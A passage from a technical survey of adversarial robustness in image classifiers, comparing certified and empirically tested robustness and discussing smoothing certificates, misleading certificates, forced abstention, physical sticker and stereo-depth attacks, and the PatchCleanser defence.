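*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without robustness proofs that had just been accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It found that seven of the nine worked largely by making gradients useless to the attacker. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, within the budgets set in each defence's original paper.

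Suppose such a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels before passing it to the network. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere, and an ordinary gradient attack has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the real rounding step to compute the prediction, but treating it as if it left values unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the attack.

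They also described warning signs. An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image, so if accuracy doesn't fall to zero, the attack is faulty. A search that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does. Testers can now automate some of these checks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that one of its diagnostics caught 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients.

Even after these lessons, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, although each defence had come with an attempt at adaptive testing. One defence kept only the strongest activations in each layer. Tiny changes to the image switched units on and off, which made the error change abruptly and its local slope misleading. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the slope from many points around the image, and accuracy fell to nearly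 zero.

In Croce and Hein's 2020 paper, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracies of different defences by very different amounts. Jin and Rinard had reported 71.22% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a defence that trains the network to give similar outputs for nearby inputs. AutoAttack reduced this to 1.35%. The adversarially trained model of Madry and colleagues, from 2018, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. The published numbers had therefore put Jin and Rinard's model 24 points ahead, even though it had almost no robustness.

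So a tested robustness figure can be too high by almost its whole value. But the large drops occurred in defences that interfered with the attack's search, and plain adversarial training has held up much better.

### The best figures at the same budget

A fair comparison uses the same images, norm and perturbation budget for certified and tested robustness. Mixing norms can mislead badly, because results vary widely between them. *Auto-ART* measured an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points across norms for ten CIFAR-10 models. The tested figures below are the top RobustBench entries listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The certified figures come from SortNet in the first row and from Carlini and colleagues' diffusion-based smoothing in the two ℓ2 rows. A dash means there is no comparable result.

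| | Tested model: clean | Tested model: under attack | Certified model: clean | Certified model: certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 54.84% | 40.39% | 34.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 (about 128/255) | 95.51% | 87.28% | 91.2% | 65.5% | 21.8 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | – | – | 82.8% | 71.1% | – |

The ImageNet ℓ∞ row has no certified result because smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1 to cover the ℓ∞ budget, and certified training has only reached ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels with a budget of 1/255. The ImageNet ℓ2 row has no tested result because RobustBench has no such category. Even so, the certified model's true robust accuracy must be at least its certified accuracy of 71.1% and can't exceed its clean accuracy of 82.8%.

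A radius of 6.1 is twelve times what its certificate covers, so the last two rows don't show that the smoothed model is the more robust one.

The last row leaves out Hedayatnia and colleagues' newer 74%, which comes from only 100 images.

The models in each row also differ in size and training data, and certified and tested robustness have advanced at different times. Bunzel notes that the newest of the 186 ranked models dates from 2024. Adaptive attacks could lower these models' scores, but the ranking does not include newer training methods that might raise the top scores.

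Clean accuracy deserves as much attention as robust accuracy. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of images right. The most attack-resistant model at 8/255 scores about 6 points lower, and the best certified model scores another 39 points below that. On ImageNet, the top tested model is 12.2 points below the best ordinary one. Bunzel argues that robustness papers hide this loss of accuracy by leaving the ordinary model out of their comparisons. The omission matters even more for certified models.

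### Splitting the gap

The gap compares two different models, so it mixes two different effects. Call the best tested model $A$ and the best certified model $B$. Write $E$ for a model's empirical robust accuracy and $C$ for its certified accuracy. Then

$$E(A) - C(B) = \underbrace{[E(A) - E(B)]}_{\text{price of certifiability}} + \underbrace{[E(B) - C(B)]}_{\text{unresolved share}}.$$

The robustness lost by making a model certifiable is how much worse model $B$ does than model $A$ under the same attacks. The unresolved share is the part of the test set on which attacks against $B$ failed but the proof method could not prove $B$ robust. Weak proofs and weak attacks both increase this share.

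SortNet's accuracy under attack can't exceed its clean accuracy of 54.84%. In the first row of the table, the requirement that the model be certifiable therefore accounts for at least 75.28 − 54.84 = 20.4 points of the gap, and the unresolved share is at most 14.5 points.

When a paper attacks its own certified model, we can calculate exactly what share of images withstand the attack but have no certificate. Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on interval bounds. It classified 49.49% of clean images correctly and 34.77% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 32.04% had a certificate at that size. The difference between attacked and certified accuracy was only 2.7 points, and a stronger attack than the ordinary gradient attack they used could only have narrowed it.

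The loss from certifiability is 9.3 points when this network is compared with Madry and colleagues' model, also from 2018. The network trails the 2024 leader by 40.5 points, but that gap is not a fair measure of the loss because the leader is also far larger and benefits from six years of progress in training.

The unresolved share isn't always the smaller part, as the two networks trained for 2/255 in Ladner and colleagues' competition report show. Assuming α,β-CROWN failed to resolve correctly classified images only when it ran out of time, the unresolved shares are its time-outs, 14.33% for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower. Adding these to the certified accuracies gives accuracies under attack of 74.61% and 72.62%, respectively. The wider network would therefore do better under attack, even though the narrower one has the higher certified accuracy.

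| Model A | Model B | Budget | Total gap | Price of certifiability | Unresolved share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 leader | SortNet | 8/255 | 34.9 | at least 20.4 | at most 14.5 |
| 2024 leader | Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 2.7 |
| Madry and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | 12.0 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Wider network | Narrower network | 2/255 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

Certifying model $A$ directly would avoid this problem but leave nearly all cases unresolved, as happened in Melis and colleagues' small trial on adversarially trained networks. Mangal and colleagues cite a small adversarially trained network on which the best verifiers could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases. They conclude that certification is mainly useful for models trained with it in mind.

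### Attacking a smoothed classifier beyond its certified radius

Attacks just outside the certified radius can show how conservative smoothing certificates are. Cohen and colleagues ran such attacks on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that the classifier labelled correctly and certified to a radius $R$, they searched for an adversarial example within $1.5R$ and then within $2R$. They found one for 17% of the images at $1.5R$ and for 53% at $2R$.

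For just over half of the images, then, the true radius is less than twice the certified one. That is fairly tight for a proof that assumes nothing about the network. If the base classifier were linear, there would always be an adversarial example just beyond $R$. The attack failed on 83% of images at $1.5R$, which suggests that a real network is often more robust than this worst case, though the attack may have missed some adversarial examples.

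The attack was probably too weak in some cases, because the attacker has to estimate the smoothed classifier's gradient from a limited number of noisy copies of the image. Repeating the experiment with Salman and colleagues' later attack would probably succeed on more images at both distances.

Some of the gap comes from sampling, which limits the radius that can be certified, rather than from the theorem. In this experiment, which allowed a 1% failure rate, the largest certifiable radius was about 0.98, even for an image that is safe at several times that distance.

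Certificates could understate robust accuracy substantially. Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.5 certified 37% of images at a radius of 1.0 and 29% at 1.5. If every true radius were 1.5 times the certified one, the true robust accuracy at 1.5 would be at least 37%, which is 8 points above the certified figure. The successful attacks at $1.5R$ rule this out for some images, so 8 points is only a rough guide.

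Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If one model's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack at the same budget, the first model is more robust at that budget, however loose the bounds are. Cohen and colleagues also attacked an undefended network with the same architecture as their smoothed classifier, and over much of the range of radii its accuracy under attack fell below the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy. Neither CIFAR-10 row in the table of best figures allows such a conclusion, because the higher figure in each is the tested model's accuracy under attack, which is only an upper bound.

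### Why tighter bounds can train worse models

Training with tighter bounds often makes ℓ∞ certificates worse, which suggests that loose bounds are not the main obstacle. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that a bound's continuity and sensitivity matter as well as its tightness. Continuity means that the bound does not jump when the weights change slightly, and sensitivity is how complicated the bound's dependence on the weights is.

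CROWN's lower bound on a single ReLU can jump when the weights change slightly. A common rule sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if the neuron's input interval extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. If the interval runs from −1.99 to 2.01, the slope is 1 and the line's lowest value is −1.99. If a tiny change in the weights shifts the interval to between −2.01 and 1.99, the slope becomes 0 and the line's lowest value jumps to 0. Training follows gradients, which don't reflect such a jump. Interval bounds on the same neuron barely move, with the ReLU's output range changing from between 0 and 2.01 to between 0 and 1.99.

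Intervals have a cost of their own, which Mao, Müller and colleagues analysed in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023). Take two linear layers in a row, with matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and input half-widths $r$. The true half-widths of the output and the ones that interval propagation computes are

$$|W_2 W_1|\,r \qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,r.$$

They are equal only if all the paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. In the earlier toy network, the effects of $x_1$ through the two neurons cancelled, but the interval calculation did not capture this.

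Cancellation is normal in an untrained network. With 1,000 intermediate neurons and random weights of +1 or −1, 1,000 paths connect each input to each output. Their contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 25 on average, ignoring sign. The interval calculation doesn't account for this cancellation and uses the full 1,000, so the interval is about 40 times too wide after two layers. Training on intervals pushes the network towards weights with little cancellation, which makes the intervals accurate but rules out many functions the network could otherwise learn.

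This explains the pattern in Gowal and colleagues' figures. Their training method made the network easier to verify, which kept the unresolved share small but also limited clean accuracy to 49.49%. A better verifier could recover at most the 2.7 points that remain unresolved. Any further gain requires a network that learned more during training. Recent methods that mix ordinary attacks into training let the network learn more, but with slightly looser intervals.

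Mangal and colleagues argue that a classifier need not lose accuracy to be certifiably robust. If any two images with different correct labels are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, then a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate, robust at budget $\epsilon$ and easy to certify. One such classifier gives each label a score equal to minus the distance from the input to the nearest possible image with that label. A real image of a panda then scores 0 for "panda" and at most $-2\epsilon$ for every other label. A change of size $\|\delta\|$ can move each score by at most $\|\delta\|$, so "panda" keeps the highest score while $\|\delta\| < \epsilon$.

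The separation assumption appears to hold for the usual benchmarks. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the 0.063 required for a budget of 8/255.

But the construction depends on knowing every possible image of every class. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which does poorly on new photographs. So the argument shows that an accurate certifiable model can exist, but not whether training on a realistic amount of data can find one. Mangal and colleagues are hopeful about Lipschitz networks, and Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt gives some support for that hope. Its largest CIFAR-10 version reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 68.6% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255.

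### Are the certificates too low or the test scores too high?

When researchers have applied both proofs and attacks to the same network, the attacks have measured its robustness accurately. Tjeng and colleagues closed the gap completely on a small digit classifier, and on another small network, corrected attacks came within 0.46 points of the proven figure. For Gowal and colleagues' network, the tested figure can't be more than 2.7 points too high. But all of these networks are easy to certify, and probably easy to attack for the same reasons, so they are weak evidence about a large model trained without regard for proofs.

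There is some reason to doubt the current leader's score. It uses MeanSparse, a technique that produced the top model in all four RobustBench categories that Bunzel studied. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The slope is zero inside that band, and flat steps like this have caused gradient attacks to miss adversarial examples before. The score may still be right, because the Square attack needs no gradients and the models underneath MeanSparse already had adversarial training. But an adaptive attack on that step seems more useful than running the standard set again.

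For the ℓ∞ row, the conclusion would change only if the leader's tested accuracy were far too high. SortNet's true robust accuracy is at most 54.84%, so the leader would have to lose more than 20 points before the two could be equal. Jin and Rinard's defence lost far more than that, while Madry and colleagues' model lost 3. The leader is more like Madry and colleagues' model, so a loss of a few points seems much more likely than one of more than 20. Most of the ℓ∞ gap therefore looks like a real weakness of certifiable models.

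The ℓ2 row on CIFAR-10 is much less clear. The smoothed model's clean accuracy of 91.2% is above the tested model's 87.28% accuracy under attack, so the whole gap of 21.8 points could in principle consist of images on which the smoothed model is robust but has no certificate. The attacks beyond $R$ make it plausible that certificates considerably understate robustness, though that experiment used an older ImageNet classifier.

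A strong attack on the smoothed CIFAR-10 model itself, at a radius of 0.5, would give the missing $E(B)$. A score near 87% would mean that making the model certifiable barely reduces its robustness here, and that the proofs need to be tighter. A score near 65.5% would mean the certificate is nearly exact and the model itself needs improvement.

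## What does a certificate say about an image received in use?

A system in use classifies images that somebody may already have altered, and it has no access to the originals. A certificate is still useful, because if the received image has a certified radius $R$ and any alteration was smaller than $R$, the original would have received the same label.

Call the original $x$, the received image $x'$ and the certified classifier $g$. The certificate for $x'$ means that, for every image $z$,

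$$\|z - x'\| < R \;\Rightarrow\; g(z) = g(x').$$

Distance is the same in both directions, so the original is one of the images this covers:

$$\|x - x'\| = \|x' - x\| < R \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) = g(x').$$

The proof works for any norm, and for some changes that no norm describes. For example, if an attacker overwrites a small square of the picture, overwriting the same square again can restore the original. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, credit this version of the argument to *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022). The proof needs an adjustment when the attacker's allowed changes can't reverse one another. If an attacker can insert words into a text but not delete any, the certificate for the received text has to cover deletions, because deleting the inserted words restores the original. *Should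 We Pay This Much for Robustness?* calls this reversed set of changes the inverse ball.

### The operating rule

The argument gives a simple rule for running a system. Before deployment, the operator chooses a budget $\epsilon$, the largest change they assume an attacker will make. The system computes a label and a certified radius for each incoming image. If the radius is above $\epsilon$, the system acts on the label. Otherwise it abstains or refers the image to a person.

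Comparing the radius with $\epsilon$ is safer than accepting any certificate. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and an attacker makes a change of length 0.4 to an image of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "yield". The altered image can't have a valid radius above 0.4, since the original would then get the label "yield" too. But it may well have a radius of 0.3. A system that accepts any positive radius would act on "yield", while one that requires at least 0.5 would refer the image.

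With smoothing, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has a new chance of getting a false certificate each time. At the usual limit of 0.1% per run, 1,000 submissions would in the worst case have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false certificate. The operator can limit repeat submissions or set a much lower failure probability, which reduces the certified radius only slightly.

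*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) had already described a system that flags every adversarial example within the budget but may also flag harmless images. Such false alarms can be common. Yatsura and colleagues measured them for models that label every pixel of a scene, with an attacker who can overwrite 1% of the image. Their detector hides one strip of the image after another, fills in the gap, and raises an alert at any pixel whose label changes. On unaltered images, it raised alerts at about 20% of the pixels that the model had labelled correctly. The detector's guarantee is also weaker than the operating rule's because it covers only pixels that would have passed the check before the attack, which a system in use can't identify.

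### Certified errors

The rule establishes that the original would have received the same label, but that label may be wrong. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a smoothed ImageNet classifier certified 70.06% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. Only 56.08% of images had both a certificate and the right label, so about 14% had certificates for wrong labels. At that radius, one in five of the images the system accepted would be wrongly labeled, even without an attacker.

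An invented example shows how the different kinds of error add up. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, and attackers have altered 100 of them within the budget and another 100 by more than the budget. Of the unaltered images, 56% are accepted with the right label, 14% are accepted with a wrong one, and 30% are referred. These are the rates just given, rounded. The rates for the altered images are assumptions.

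| Images received | Number | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9,800 | 5,488 | 1,372 | 2,940 |
| Altered within the budget | 100 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Altered by more than the budget | 100 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,538 | 1,442 | 3,020 |

The classifier would have given the 10 wrongly accepted images within the budget the same wrong labels without the alteration, so they are not successes for the attacker. The 60 larger alterations can be successes, and the rule offers no protection against them. But ordinary mistakes make up 95% of the wrong acceptances here.

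That share depends heavily on the classifier. A system for a narrower task might wrongly certify only 1% of unaltered images, or 98 in this example. The 60 large alterations would then cause more than a third of the wrong acceptances, so the operator would have much more reason to worry about them.

### Misleading certificates

An attacker who ignores the budget can try to get both a wrong label and a large certified radius. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows that this is possible with changes that are large in the ℓ2 norm but look mild because they are smooth and keep the colour balance. The certificates on such images are correct, since every image within the certified radius gets the same wrong label and the original lies outside that radius.

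The radius often gives no hint that anything is wrong. These are the average certified radii that Ghiasi and colleagues measured for smoothed classifiers:

| | Natural images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper says that the altered images had larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this holds only at the lowest noise level. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because it tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels. The problem also occurs with methods other than smoothing. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval and linear bounds for a budget of 8/255, about 33% of the altered images were misclassified and certified, while only 28% to 29% of natural images were correctly classified and certified.

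*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, by Vo, Haq and colleagues, reports similar results on ImageNet with smaller changes. In one example, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40. The altered version, after a change of length 4, had a wrong label and a radius of 1.23. A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a user study, people judged the new images more natural than those from the older attack 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. Of the three defences tested, the one that removes noise with a diffusion model resisted the attack best.

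A budget above 4 would make the system refer that altered photograph. But with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 noisy copies, no image can have a radius above 3.81, so the system would refer every other image as well. Operators therefore can't solve the problem by raising the budget. They also shouldn't treat a large radius as a sign that an image is genuine or that its label is right.

### The case against relying on certificates

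Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more security theatre than security. When the model labels a photograph correctly, the nearest image with a different label may be an adversarial example, but when an attacker has already altered the photograph, that nearest image may be one the model labels correctly. Clean and attacked images can both receive certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether an image was attacked. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on.

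A defender of the operating rule can accept all of this except the conclusion. On this view, the rule establishes that any attack within the budget made no difference to the label, which is enough to act on even though the rule isn't meant to detect attacks. Cullen and colleagues grant that the label stays constant if the attacker is known to be bounded in the certified norm.

The main disagreement is over whether an operator can ever know that the changes to an image are below 0.5. A stranger who uploads a picture can make larger changes, and the misleading certificates show that these need not look suspicious. This seems the strongest objection to the rule. The rule is still useful because it removes every successful attack within the budget, so the attacker has to make a larger change than before. But the operator can't describe the result as protection against adversarial examples in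 general.

Cullen and colleagues also object to the word "guarantee", because an operator who believes that a model is provably robust may see no need for other security measures. They compare this risk with differential privacy, where companies could use a formal privacy guarantee as advertising. They call for research on how users understand certificates but don't measure it themselves, so the size of the danger is unknown. A supplier could reduce it by stating the norm, the budget, the failure probability and the rate of certified errors next to any claim of a guarantee.

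Many buyers would still be unable to judge the product from such a statement, according to the same paper. A radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know whether other images in their data typically lie within that distance. Papers also rarely compare methods by computing time, memory and how well the work can be split across processors. The annual competition for verifiers makes some of these comparisons, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Results on the standard research datasets may also not carry over to a buyer's own images. The operating rule doesn't help here, because it needs a budget and gives no way to choose one.

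Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none by warning that overselling certificates could make operators complacent and draw attention away from other defences. That is plausible, but it is a reason to describe certificates accurately rather than to do without them. They also disagree that researchers can leave public communication for later because these tools are still meant for specialists. They argue that specialists need to understand the limits too, and that people without technical training may rely on the results.

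### Forced abstention

Because the operating rule lets the system refuse to accept a label, an attacker who can't change an accepted label may still be able to cause a refusal. In experiments by Vo and colleagues, changes too small to produce a misleading certificate often made the classifier abstain. In one setting, they did so on 84% of the images.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied attackers who interfere with training. The resulting model behaves normally on ordinary images but loses many of its certificates on images that contain a chosen mark. Adding 1% of poisoned training images was enough. For a digit classifier trained to be provably robust, 97.2% of ordinary test images were still certified at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, but only 33.8% of images with the mark were. Certified accuracy measured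 before deployment would not reveal the problem, because the test images don't contain the mark.

If nobody has tampered with the model, a designer can bound the effect of an attack within the budget $\epsilon$. Changing an image by $\delta$ lowers the certified radius from a Lipschitz network by at most $\|\delta\|$. The same is true of smoothing, apart from sampling error. An image with a radius above $2\epsilon$ therefore keeps a radius above $\epsilon$ after any such attack, and the system still accepts it.

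In the ImageNet results of Sun, Mao and Vechev, the classifier with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% of images correctly at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. An attacker who can change each image by no more than 0.5 could therefore turn correct acceptances into referrals for at most about 12 in every 100 images. Larger changes could force more referrals, and this calculation does not limit how many.

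Zhou and colleagues measured the equivalent drop for attackers who overwrite a square of the image. They call an image round-trip certified if it is certified and would keep its label and stay certified after any such attack. With squares 16 pixels wide, their method certified 57.8% of ImageNet images correctly, and 38.7% were also round-trip certified. With 32-pixel squares, the figures were 39.5% and 15.6%.

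Some defences can never certify a successfully attacked image. PatchCURE, an earlier method, covers different areas of the image in turn and issues a certificate only if the label never changes. If an attacker's square has changed the label of the full image, covering that square restores the original label, so the labels differ and PatchCURE issues no certificate. PatchCURE correctly certifies 63.5% of unaltered ImageNet images with 16-pixel squares, more than the newer method from Zhou and colleagues. But when Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images, PatchCURE certified none of those on which the attack had fooled the underlying classifier, while the newer method certified 35.1% of them with the right label. An operator who chose PatchCURE for its higher certified accuracy would have to refer all of these images.

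### What the fallback has to handle

Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect on the whole system with two formulas. If $a$ is the share of images on which the model abstains, then the average usefulness $u$ and the average cost $c$ per image are

$$u_{\text{total}} = (1-a)\,u_{\text{model}} + a\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

A model might be right on 95% of the images it accepts and hand the rest to a simple automatic fallback that is right on 60%. An attacker who raises the abstention rate from 5% to 95% would then reduce overall accuracy from about 93% to 62%.

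A human reviewer keeps accuracy high but takes seconds instead of milliseconds, roughly 1,000 times as long as the model. The same attack therefore raises the average time per image from 51 to 951 times the model's own time. A team hired for the normal number of referrals would soon have a long queue. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends programs to human reviewers when its malware detector abstains. An attacker who triggers enough abstentions can delay everyone's updates. Similarly, a sticker on a traffic sign could make a car's recognition system abstain, so the driver has to take over each time.

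During an attack, nearly every image may reach the fallback, so it needs enough capacity to handle that load safely. An ordinary network is a poor choice because an attacker can force an abstention and then fool the fallback too. Refusing to act works for a door lock, provided that somebody can still let people in. A moving car needs a response that is safe without immediate human help, and stopping is not safe on every road.

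### Who should see the radius

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that published radii can help attackers find smaller harmful changes, and they advise keeping certificates and class scores confidential. A public service can do this by returning only a label or a notice of referral, while its operators and auditors see the radius. This protection is limited, because an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radii. The operating rule's guarantee holds whether or not the radii are confidential, because it already assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model.

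## Do certificates cover real attacks and tasks beyond classification?

The norm-limited certificates described so far do not cover most attacks on real cameras. They cover a tiny change to every pixel value, while a sticker or projector changes one part of the scene a great deal. Even without an attacker, a tilted camera, a blurred lens or fog can change nearly every pixel value by a lot. Researchers have built other certificates for stickers and for simple transformations such as rotation, and have extended smoothing to tasks such as detecting objects and answering questions about pictures.

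A sticker or a change in brightness can alter an image far more than smoothing can certify against. A square sticker that fills 2% of a 224 by 224 colour photograph covers about 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. Changing each of those values by half the full range gives an ℓ2 length of about 28. Brightening the whole photograph by a tenth of the range gives about 39. Smoothing certifies fewer than a third of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

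A norm limit also allows changes that these attackers can't make. To use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fully, an attacker has to set every pixel value in the file. Someone who uploads a picture can do this easily, but it is close to impossible for someone who can only alter the scene in front of the lens.

### Attacks on cars and depth cameras

Published sticker attacks usually fail on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide traffic signs from four recent car models from leading US brands. They reproduced three attacks from earlier papers and designed stickers for each against two publicly available detectors, because the cars' own software is secret. This gave six sticker designs. One car could read both stop signs and speed-limit signs, and the others could read one kind each, so there were five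 pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations with the stickers. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in bright sun.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations never worked, and the other two hid a stop sign from the same car on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacker had not designed the sticker for. Three successful runs are weak evidence of reliability, though, because a sticker that works 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row in about 6% of such tests.

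Part of the explanation may lie outside the neural network, in how cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after seeing it for a second, even when the researchers then hid it for a minute, and dropped it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. If it has an independent 90% chance of working at each of ten such moments, it hides the sign throughout only about 35% of the time. A fake sign needs just one detection, so even one with a 10% chance at each moment would succeed about 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues included this memory in the scoring, some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

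Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled had a memory and the only car without one resisted all six designs.

Other physical attacks aim at distance rather than labels. A stereo system has two cameras side by side and measures how far each point shifts between their pictures. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, the focal length is $f$ pixels and the shift is $d$ pixels, the point is at a distance of

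$$z = \frac{fB}{d}.$$

With cameras 0.3 metres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 30 pixels between the two images means the surface is 10 metres away. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels line up the stripes just as well, so the system may place the surface at 15 metres or at 7.5.

A team led by Sara Rampazzi exploited this weakness by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). An autonomous vehicle's perception system then placed part of the patterned vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The weakness appeared in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. A striped fence can cause the same error without an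 attacker. The announcement shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rates.

Repetition alone may not be enough on a small surface. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7, so the paper used more structured patterns. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) likewise combined repeated blocks with gaps for its outdoor tests, in which a ground vehicle approached printed patches from 10 metres to 2. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole vehicle with a texture meant to blend it into the background of the depth map.

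A certificate for an image label doesn't cover these errors. A more robust network might not prevent them either, because the two pictures match at several distances.

### How PatchCleanser certifies against a sticker

A sticker is easier to defend against in one respect, because it leaves the rest of the picture untouched. A patch certificate covers an attacker who can put anything inside a small region, anywhere in the image, but can't change anything outside it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this limit to build a defence that works with any image classifier.

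The defence covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks. For a 32-pixel-wide patch on a 224-by-224 image, it uses a six-by-six grid of masks. Each mask is 64 pixels wide, and neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart. They overlap enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it.

In the first round, the system applies each of the 36 masks separately and labels the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they don't, it runs a second round for each mask whose label differs from the majority, keeping that mask in place and adding every other mask in turn. If all the labels in a mask's second round match its first-round label, the system returns that label. If no mask passes this test, the system returns the majority label.

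The certificate requires a check on the clean image. With 36 masks there are 666 ways to apply one or two of them, and the classifier must give the right label every time. Suppose it labels all 666 versions of a photograph "dog", and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask, call it A, hides the patch completely. The attacked image with mask A is identical to the clean image with mask A, so its label is "dog". This rules out each way in which the system could return a wrong label such as "cat":

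- The first round can't agree on "cat", because mask A gives "dog".
- A mask that gives "cat" can't pass the second round, because adding mask A hides the patch and gives "dog" again.
- "Cat" can't win as the majority label. In that case "dog" is a differing label, and mask A passes the second round, since the patch is already hidden and every second mask gives "dog". The system therefore returns "dog" before it falls back on the majority.

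This proof is deterministic and holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. But the check needs the clean image and its correct label, so unlike the method of Zhou and colleagues, it can't certify an image that may already contain a sticker.

These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a standard classifier that labels 84.8% of images correctly without the defence:

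| What the attacker may add | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 59.0% |
| One square, 8% (64 pixels wide) | 46.1% |
| One square, 25% (112 pixels wide) | 20.5% |
| Any rectangle of up to 1% (500 images) | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each (500 images) | 45.8% |

PatchCleanser reduces accuracy on unaltered images very little. With masks for a patch covering 2% of the image, it labels 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. The best earlier certified defence labelled 54.6% correctly and certified 26.0%. Most earlier methods had to restrict each part of the network to a small region of the image, a restriction that PatchCleanser removed.

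### The assumption about patch size

The guarantee depends on a patch size that the operator chooses in advance, and it can fail if the real patch is one pixel wider. With 64-pixel-wide masks starting at pixels 0 and 33, neither mask fully covers a 33-pixel patch starting at pixel 32.

An operator can choose masks for a larger patch, but this lowers the share of images certified, even if the attacker uses a smaller patch. Masks for a 64-pixel patch certify 46.1% of images whether the attacker uses 64 pixels or 32, because the check depends only on the masks. Xiang and colleagues needed six mask shapes to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. Several separate patches are harder still to certify against, because the check for two patches involves up to four masks at once.

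For road signs, the size of a sticker can at least be estimated. If the system first crops the picture to the sign, a sticker a fifth as wide as the sign covers about 4% of the crop at any distance. In an uncropped street scene, the same sticker covers more pixels as the car approaches. A projector that lights the whole sign violates the assumption that the attack covers only a small part of the crop.

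### Later patch results

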